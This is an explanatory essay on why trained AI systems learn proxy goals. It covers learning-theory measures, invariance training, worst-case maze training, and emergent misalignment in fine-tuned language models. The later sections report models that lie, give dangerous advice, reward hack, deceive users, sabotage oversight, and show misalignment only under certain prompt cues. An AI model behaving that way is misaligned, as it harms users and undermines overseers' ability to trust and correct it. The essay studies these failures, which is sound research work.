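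The conclusion is roughly right, but the reason is the multiplicity rather than the LLC. When each function in turn is taken as the correct answer, with enough data to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to the LLC, however many parameters it contains. Both functions therefore have an LLC of 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for 1, which favors x⁴ by a factor of about (log n)⁴. This factor is already several thousand when n is 10,000, although it grows more slowly than any power of n.

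Another model, f(x) = a³ + bx, gives a precise example of the objection. In this model, the function x has an LLC of 2/3 and the constant function 1 has an LLC of 1. Defenders of the theory accepted that such models exist, but replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model.

Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory doesn't ignore the data distribution, the prior or the parameter-function map, because the LLC depends on all three together. This answers the charge that the theory leaves out the map. The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's average error on new data is about λ/n. But it doesn't predict which functions a given architecture will make simple, and someone still has to work that out for each one.

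The critics also point out that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good test scores. This objection matters less for learned goals, because even unlimited training data may not determine which goal is learned, so it would still be useful to know which one a learner favors in that limit. A forecaster also doesn't need low-LLC goals to look simple to people, as long as the LLC can be measured and training favors those goals.

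A longer program can even have a lower LLC than a shorter one. Suppose a computer sometimes misreads the program it is running, and treat the chance of misreading each bit as a parameter. An ordinary bit that affects the output adds 1/2 to the LLC. If the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of that bit, the bit adds at most 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 for one misreading and 1/4 for two. If these contributions add up, twelve bits that are each protected against a single error could therefore add at most 4 to the LLC, while ten unprotected bits add 5. An argument that one goal is simpler because it takes fewer words to state could fail for this reason alone. Nobody knows whether training a neural network favors error correction in the same way.

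Description length and the LLC are still related. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that Solomonoff induction's code for n examples is at most about nL + λ log n nats long, plus a constant for describing the statistical model. Data that a low-LLC solution predicts well therefore have a short description. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a function with a short description has a low LLC in a given network.

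### From the posterior to gradient descent

All of these predictions concern a Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent follows a single path through parameter space. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent picks a given function about as often as random sampling does, which gives some support for treating gradient descent and the posterior alike. Wang and Murfet call the link between them "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Levine calls it "a central open question".

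The bracket experiment gives a reason for doubt. The training set had 200,000 sequences, so an LLC difference of 1 should make one rule about 200,000 times as likely as the other. Yet the networks trained on the original data didn't all learn the same rule. For the posterior odds to be 70 to 30 with that much data, the two LLCs could differ by only about 0.07, unless the constant factors omitted from the formula happened to cancel a larger difference. It seems more likely that the random starting parameters and the order of the examples determined which solution each network reached first, and that the network then stayed there.

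The timing in Elliott and colleagues' experiment doesn't match the formula either. With α = 0.6, a mouse in phase 2 misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, which lowers its average reward by roughly 0.37. For an LLC gap of 202.5, the posterior should switch to the cheese-seeking solution after about 4,600 episodes, less than half of one training batch. But the mouse whose training the paper describes in detail was still heading for the corner after 2,000 batches, or around 19 million episodes. We shouldn't take 4,600 literally, because doubling all the rewards would roughly halve it without changing the task. Elliott and colleagues claim to predict only the order of the stages and the rise in the LLC, not the timing. Still, a forecaster couldn't use the formula to estimate how long to train before the mouse stops heading for the corner.

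*Grokking* is another case where training lags behind the posterior. A network first memorizes its training examples and then, sometimes much later, abruptly starts getting new ones right. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this in small networks that learn to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They conclude that the memorizing solution has the higher LLC, so the posterior favors the general one. Because the training data stay the same, this is true even while the network still has the memorizing solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat the timing of the switch as a separate question about the optimizer.

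*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy predicts the rate of such transitions, and examines how the LLC grows with task difficulty. Some results in these small models followed known scaling laws, while others departed from the theory.

### Comparing goals before training

To estimate a solution's LLC, researchers normally need a network that has already learned it. Wang and Murfet could compare their two rules only because earlier training runs had produced networks that learned each one. If every network had learned to count, they would have had no nesting network to measure and perhaps no reason to suspect that one was possible. The measurements also require a lot of computing. In the language model experiment, they took about 500 times as much as training the model, though Wang and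 Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

Formulas for the LLC could remove the need for trained examples. Cullen and colleagues derived some for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. When such a network adds numbers modulo p, each distinct hidden neuron that a solution uses contributes (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, up to a maximum. For p = 11, that is 16 per neuron, so a solution that uses ten fewer neurons has an LLC lower by 160. The formula assumes that the neurons have no special relationships with one another, and highly structured solutions may violate this assumption. Using it also requires knowing how each solution works. No comparable formula exists for the mouse's network, which has 15 convolutional layers.

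Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC of their trained mice using only mazes with the cheese in the corner, where going to the corner and going to the cheese both earn full reward. Applying the theory to a perfect proxy requires this comparison. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when a mouse switched from the corner to the cheese, although its reward in those mazes stayed the same. But the estimates varied far more, both between seeds and within a single phase, than those from the original mix of mazes. They think better settings for the estimator might reduce this variation. The measurements so far don't establish which goal has the lower LLC when the cheese is always in the corner.

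## Can training for invariance or low worst-case regret fix the learned goal?

The theories so far try to predict which of several solutions that fit the training data a network will learn. Designers could instead change the training so that the proxy no longer fits. If going to the corner earned the mouse a bad score in training, designers would not need to know whether corners are simpler than cheese for its network to learn. Some researchers penalize a network for relying on correlations that vary between data sources. Others train an agent on the situations where its score falls furthest below the best achievable score.

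### Causes and stable correlations

A predictor that relies on the causes of something can keep working when other parts of the world change. Suppose rainfall X₁ raises a river's level Y, and a gauge measures that level as X₂. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses equations of this form, where Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. If σ² is 10, the most accurate linear predictor gives the gauge a weight of 0.91 and rainfall a weight of 0.09. Its average squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a predictor that uses rainfall alone. But if the gauge jams at one million, the first predictor is wrong by about 910,000, while the rainfall predictor is as accurate as before.

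The example also suggests how to find causes without knowing them in advance. When rainfall is the only input, its best weight is 1 on every river. When we add the gauge, the best weights depend on σ², which may differ between rivers. A relationship that changes between data sources is probably unreliable.

This matters for images, where nobody can write down which pixels cause what. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns to recognize cows by the grass behind them. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue. Developers normally shuffle the two collections together, which destroys this information.

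Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the collections apart and calls each one an environment. It splits the network into a representation Φ, which computes features of the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Training then has to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), such that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ includes the grass, the best w differs between the two countries, so Φ has to leave it out.

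The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty in practice:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here w is a single number that multiplies the network's output. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative isn't zero, and the training objective adds a penalty whose size depends on λ.

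### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a random 25% of the labels were wrong. Each image was red or green, and the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, it matched only 10% of the time.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two cues, digit and color, each +1 or −1, which makes the objective easy to calculate by hand. If the network outputs c times one cue and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative in the penalty is c² − cm, where m is the average product of the cue and the label.

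For the digit, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both derivatives zero. For color, m is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so only c = 0 makes both derivatives zero. The best compromise is c = 0.7. The table compares the two rules.

| Rule | Loss, both environments | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × color | 0.325 + 0.185 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 × digit | 0.375 + 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

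Ordinary training corresponds to λ = 0 and prefers color. With a large enough penalty, the digit rule wins.

The experiment with real networks gave similar results. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73% that a network trained on gray images achieved in the test environment. The best possible accuracy without using color is 75%, because some labels are wrong.

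If the mouse's cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the corner predicts the right path in every environment, however we divide the mazes. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore both satisfy IRM's constraint. If the cheese were in the corner in 80% of one batch of mazes and 90% of another, IRM could reject the corner. But the cheese would then be the better guide in both batches, so ordinary training would also learn to use it, given enough data and optimization. IRM can help most when the proxy is the better predictor during training, as it was in the digit task because of the wrong labels.

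### How the method can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while d others have relationships that vary. If the network's input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss generally still uses some of the varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Photographs could easily have hundreds of varying features, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct sources.

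For nonlinear networks, adding environments may not help unless they cover nearly everything that could happen. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training data and all the features elsewhere. It differs from the ideal predictor on a tiny share of training inputs (at most about one in 37 trillion for one choice of settings with 1,000 varying features), so the penalty is almost zero. But in a different enough environment it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and if the correlations reverse, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

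This is the earlier problem of two functions that agree throughout training, but with a new objective. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. To predict that, we would again need to know the network's inductive bias.

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version of IRM can fail even with two cues. In their setup, the digit matched the label 90% of the time, while color matched it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where color matched only 10% of the time, the ideal invariant predictor had a loss of 0.18 and ordinary training had a loss of 0.28. The practical version of IRM had a loss of 0.38, so it relied on color more than ordinary training did. Adding more training environments of the same kind didn't change which predictor it learned, as long as color matched the label more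 than 72% of the time in each.

This happens because w is a single number, so the penalty measures only whether scaling all the outputs together would help. The bad predictor is slightly overconfident when digit and color agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel out. The exact version of IRM would have ruled it out. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this variant, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse.

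They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRM partly by accuracy in the test environment, but didn't do this for ordinary training. A developer who doesn't know what will change can't choose settings this way.

### Careful baselines

*Domain generalization* means training on several data sources and testing on one that was left out. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods, including IRM, which both researchers had helped develop. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. One contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another contains pictures of wild animals from different camera locations. They trained 45,900 networks, giving every method the same architecture and the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

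No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table shows percent accuracy on the source left out of training, for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, colored digits | IRM, colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples from the training sources | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
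| Each training source in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test source itself | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's large advantage on the colored digits appeared only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test source to choose the settings. These figures average over which environment was left out, so they aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings without the test data. They don't conclude that the specialized methods are useless, since better tuning might still help some of them.

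Perhaps the causal idea is sound and the methods just fail to find the causes in images. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea more directly on tabular data, where each column has a known meaning. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome. They trained some models on only these features and others on all the features, and tested both in new domains.

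The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original domain and the new one. Nastl and Hardt also found that causal models don't lose less accuracy when the domain changes. Algorithms that try to discover causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the ones the researchers selected.

### Replies from the defenders

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the features Nastl and Hardt counted as causal did not have a stable relationship with the outcome, while some non-causal features did, so it isn't surprising that adding them helped. On this view, the experiment doesn't refute the theory of causal prediction, because the theory's assumptions didn't hold in these datasets. That is a fair defense, but it doesn't help a designer who has to choose features before seeing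 the new domain. If informed researchers can't tell which causes are stable, the designer probably can't either.

Another reply is that a benchmark's average over domains can hide very poor performance in one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a method that was only competitive on average but had the best accuracy in the worst domain, and calls for more datasets that reveal worst-case behavior. This matters for learned goals because an agent that competently does the wrong thing in one situation may do more harm there than it does good in many others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question the datasets, asking why a network that has seen only photographs should be able to classify cartoons when anyone who needed it to could collect a few cartoons.

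According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), specialized methods do best when the misleading cue is simple and its relationship with the label changes a lot, as with colored digits. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once. A mouse that goes to the corner resembles the colored digits more than DomainBed's cartoons, so DomainBed may be too pessimistic a guide to goal misgeneralization. But the paper's gains are small even on colored digits. In a version of the task with 500 training images, IRM scored 72% and ordinary training 69%, each with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91% and 90%.

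Other recent results are mixed. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods generalized poorly on three benchmarks with misleading cues, and that some did worse than ordinary training. Its own method did much better on two of the benchmarks, which use photographs of birds and faces, but it used a few unlabeled images from the new domain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images on a wider range of misleading cues, and the best model at the time scored 37.9%. The paper notes that earlier remedies typically require someone to know the misleading cue in advance.

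*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often does better than training for invariance. The training sources usually don't determine which features are stable, and the stable features alone may predict poorly. For example, a model that predicts skin cancer only from its causes has to ignore the symptoms.

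They prove that causal knowledge can still help if there are some labeled examples from the new domain. Suppose this knowledge narrows the options to two linear predictors, both of which we can fit accurately on the old data. If their errors in the new domain differ by Δ, about 1/Δ new examples are enough to choose between them, and no method can do it reliably with far fewer. Large changes between domains make Δ large, so that is when causal knowledge helps most. The theorem doesn't cover mice in mazes, but the same logic suggests that a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner would be enough to choose between a trained cheese-seeker and a trained corner-seeker.

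### Knowing causes and wanting cheese

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model has to be.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors, and the cheese is normally behind the left one with probability p. We tell the mouse that, with probability q, we have moved the cheese behind the right door. A mouse that wants cheese should go left as long as p(1 − q) is more than 1/2. If it switches to the right door when q reaches 0.375, it must be acting as if p = 0.8. We could repeat this with other changes to work out the causal relationships among everything that affects where the cheese is.

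But this calculation assumes that we know what the mouse wants. A mouse that hates cheese but has the same causal model, including p = 0.8, switches doors at the same value of q, in the opposite direction. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent models the things that affect its own utility. A mouse that wants to reach the corner can have zero regret, measured by its own utility, under every change we make without representing the cheese.

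If we measure regret by the designers' goal instead, the theorem does say that a robust cheese-seeker must understand what affects the cheese. It then assumes the very robustness we were hoping to produce. An agent needs causal knowledge to pursue the intended goal in unfamiliar situations, but it can use the same knowledge to pursue a proxy. (The theorem also excludes tasks where the agent's actions change the things its utility depends on, so finding a way through a maze is outside its scope.)

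### Training on the worst mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address the agent's goal directly, by changing which mazes it trains in. Since a corner-seeking policy can survive ordinary training when informative mazes are rare, they propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead:

minimize over policies π: max over maze distributions Λ of G(π; Λ),

where G(π; Λ) is the expected regret of π on mazes drawn from Λ. We can imagine an adversary who chooses the mazes after seeing the policy. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks only mazes where this costs the most. A maze that made up one in 10,000 of the original data might then make up all of it.

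They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also has regret of at most ε in deployment, for any mixture of mazes from the same collection. This is easy to show if the policy can see the whole maze, because some policy is then optimal in every maze and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has regret of at most ε in each maze, and so in any mixture of them. The proof assumes nothing about inductive bias, so within this collection of mazes we would not need to predict which goal that bias favors.

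It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing reward, because some mazes may have no route to the cheese. An adversary that minimizes reward could keep choosing those mazes, where the mouse has nothing to learn. The regret in such a maze is zero, because no policy could do better.

No actual training method finds the worst case exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. One saves the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to the saved mazes to produce more like them. They measured regret in each method by comparing the mouse's current reward with either the best it had ever earned in that maze or the best possible reward, calculated exactly.

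In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes had it elsewhere, and some succeeded with less, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The editing method with exact regret was highly robust in all three games at every share of exceptions tested, down to one in 100,000. Ordinary training sometimes needs few exceptions too. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels mostly redirected the agents toward it. But regret-based training depends less on luck with the particular proxy.

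In some conditions, the other combinations missed the worst case and the mouse again pursued the proxy. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are very rare, a method that only saves mazes may rarely sample one. The edits in the main experiments also couldn't turn an uninformative maze into an informative one. In a separate test, edits that could do so prevented the problem even when the original data contained no informative mazes.

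Estimating regret was harder in the game with keys and chests. The informative mazes have ten keys but only three chests, so the mouse is unlikely to do very well by chance. If it has never done better than it does now, its estimated regret is zero, even if it is missing a lot of reward. The adversary then chooses the wrong mazes. The editing method with estimated regret did worse in this game than ordinary training.

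Better estimates might fix this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to make better adversaries. If they are right, greater capability would help here, although it usually makes an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous.

### Separating the two goals

All of these methods need something in training to separate the intended goal from the proxy. IRM needs environments where the proxy's relationship with the right answer varies. Minimax-regret training needs mazes where following the proxy earns less reward. An adversary can find or build such mazes, so people don't have to design each one, but someone still has to decide what the adversary may change. If the adversary can move the cheese but not recolor it, the mouse could learn to seek anything yellow and still have zero worst-case regret over the mazes the adversary can build.

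Designers can sometimes use their own knowledge to supply the separation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe randomly changing training images as a way to remove features. For example, recoloring the digits at random would make color useless, but only someone who already suspected color would think of it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a method that searches for the classifier with the best worst-case performance, given a diagram of what may change between domains. For colored digits, the diagram has to allow the relationship between color and label to change.

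For an agent, the reward must also be right in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that designers may have specified the reward badly for cases they rarely considered. An adversary could make such a mistake worse. If the reward function wrongly penalizes good behavior in an unusual maze, that maze has high regret, so the agent will train on it until it learns to behave badly there.

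A method from Armstrong and colleagues nearly avoids the need for rewards in the new situations. They trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin. After further training on that reward function, the agent got 71.7% of randomly placed coins, compared with about 59% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got 65.4%. The method still required levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, and the higher score also required a person to choose between the two goals.

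## Could theory have foreseen how broadly narrow fine-tuning changes a language model?

Minimax-regret training protects an agent only in the kinds of mazes that the adversary can build, so designers still need some idea of what might go wrong. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, a failure that hardly anyone had thought to look for. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved harmfully when asked unrelated questions. Several explanations that researchers have since proposed rely on measurements that someone could make before fine-tuning, so we can ask whether the result was predictable.

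### Insecure code and harmful answers

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Most of its answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

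A model that sabotages code but is otherwise helpful fits all 6,000 training examples, and so does a model that is malicious on every subject. The data therefore didn't determine which one the model would become, just as training a mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the corner doesn't determine where it will go once the cheese is moved. Evans suggested in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training pushed the model to be malicious about code while nothing pushed it to stay helpful elsewhere. That explains why a broad change was possible, but not why it happened instead of a narrow one.

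In a control experiment, the user requests in the fine-tuning data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The replies contained nearly the same code, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The harmful answers therefore depended on both the code and what the request implied about the assistant's reasons for writing it.

Evans told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that no theoretical model or conceptual argument had predicted this kind of generalization, as far as Evans knew. Some commentators on Twitter thought the result was obvious, since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's reply that the team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and that those researchers hadn't expected what the team found. The survey was small, but the team ran it before publishing,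 so hindsight couldn't have influenced the answers.

### Bad advice, old bird names and cheating

Many kinds of data besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, math and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

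Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model broadly. In a 2025 paper on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on material such as outdated names for birds. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes the result as an unexpected shift in the model's identity. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused more.

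Models can also become misaligned through reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that hacking learned in the company's production reinforcement learning led to broader misalignment. Filtering out the episodes with hacks did not remove it, according to Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. But when Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, the models scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. (Whether training makes models seek reward for its own sake is a separate question.)

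Sometimes narrow fine-tuning has no broad effect, and a theory would have to predict these cases too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models tended to be more affected (r = 0.67), and stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

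### Permission to misbehave

The classroom control suggests a remedy. If some training examples contain bad behavior, developers can train the model with an instruction that requests or allows it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Anthropic has used it in production training, with a prompt that allows reward hacking.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains the effect by how much the model has left to learn. If the instruction already makes the model behave badly, training puts less pressure on the model to behave badly in general. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical version, in which a fraction k of any change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose a model flatters users 10% of the time by default and 80% of the time when told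 to, and every training example contains flattery. With the instruction, training has to raise the rate by 20 percentage points instead of 90. If k is 0.9, flattery on ordinary prompts rises by only 18 points. But if k is small, the useful skills in the training data won't carry over either.

The bad behavior may also return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retested models from the classroom control and found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after all when the question included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Inoculation prompts had the same weakness, since a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring out the misalignment even if it meant the opposite.

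Adding harmless data to the training set can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

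These models behave differently depending on the question, like a mouse that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A theory that predicted only the average rate on standard questions would have missed this, and so would a developer who tested only those questions.

### A character already in the model

According to the persona account, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Nadaf describes a version in which the training data act as evidence about their author. The table illustrates this by applying Bayes' rule to three possible authors after training on three examples of insecure code. The probabilities are made up.

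| Author | Probability before training | Chance of writing each example | After three examples | After three examples for a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99% | 1% (90% if it is for a class) | 0.01% | 99% |
| Malicious about everything | 0.9% | 90% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

A helpful author would rarely write insecure code without a warning, so three examples nearly rule that author out. If the code is for a class, a helpful author would write it too, so the probabilities stay the same. The calculation matches both the original result and the control.

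But the two malicious authors fit the data equally well, so their odds stay at 9 to 1 however many examples we add. The prediction depends entirely on the starting odds, and I could have chosen the reverse. To forecast with this account, someone would have to measure how strongly the model associates sabotaging code with other kinds of malice.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a network's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers can often tell what each one responds to. They compared 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning and tested the 1,000 whose activation had risen most. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned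 answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. The size of its increase during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The component that Wang and colleagues found could serve as an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues needed misaligned models to find the component, so they couldn't have used it to predict the original result.

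Nadaf avoided this limitation by studying Qwen2.5-14B before it had been misaligned. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found that the differences lay in similar directions, which together form a small subspace of the activations.

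Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If a model never learns the narrow behavior, there is nothing to spread, so the experiment doesn't show why the behavior spreads in an ordinary model. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after the model had learned the behavior eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. All of these results come from one model.

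### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues think talk of personas makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts the model already represents as similar to the training data.

They tested this on 822 questions from a public chatbot site, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each question were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another AI model rated how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the nearby questions weren't simply more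 likely to get harmful answers from any model.

The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

The correlation calls for caution for several reasons. Li and colleagues report it for the network layer where it was strongest, although they found the same pattern in many other layers. They also sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which hides much of the variation between individual questions. The AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. For three of the four training sets, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from how much freedom a question gives the model.

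Li and colleagues also present evidence against personas. If fine-tuning gave a model a generally evil character, it should behave like a model told to be evil. Across the four models they tested, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with an evil prompt. However, the evil-prompt results varied widely, with a correlation of +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for an Olmo model. The Olmo result is about the same as after fine-tuning. The comparison is still evidence against a character that behaves the same way everywhere, but it is less of a problem for Dubiński and colleagues' suggestion that models learn personas that depend on context.

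A model's activations differ between misaligned and aligned answers, and earlier work had found that the direction of this difference was nearly the same in models with different training data. Li and colleagues also found nearly the same direction for medical and financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. They then took an Olmo model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Nadaf found very similar changes in three misaligned models, but all three had been trained on advice.

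Askin and colleagues provide some independent support for the similarity account. They fine-tuned models on bad answers in three subjects and four kinds of task, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment spread more to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks in the same subject. A model that learned to give bad medical advice was therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

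The researchers found the same pattern in a small model that they pretrained on artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence, and they arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. Fine-tuning the model on that answer in one setting made it use that answer in others. Neither answer is harmful, so a behavior can spread this way even when the model has no concept of an evil character.

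Pretraining still affected how far the behavior spread. For the hardest task, increasing the share of "misaligned" answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other subjects, from 7% to 15%, but for the easiest task it made little difference. The behavior also spread further on tasks the model had learned well, though this comparison included only six tasks.

### Forecasts and fits

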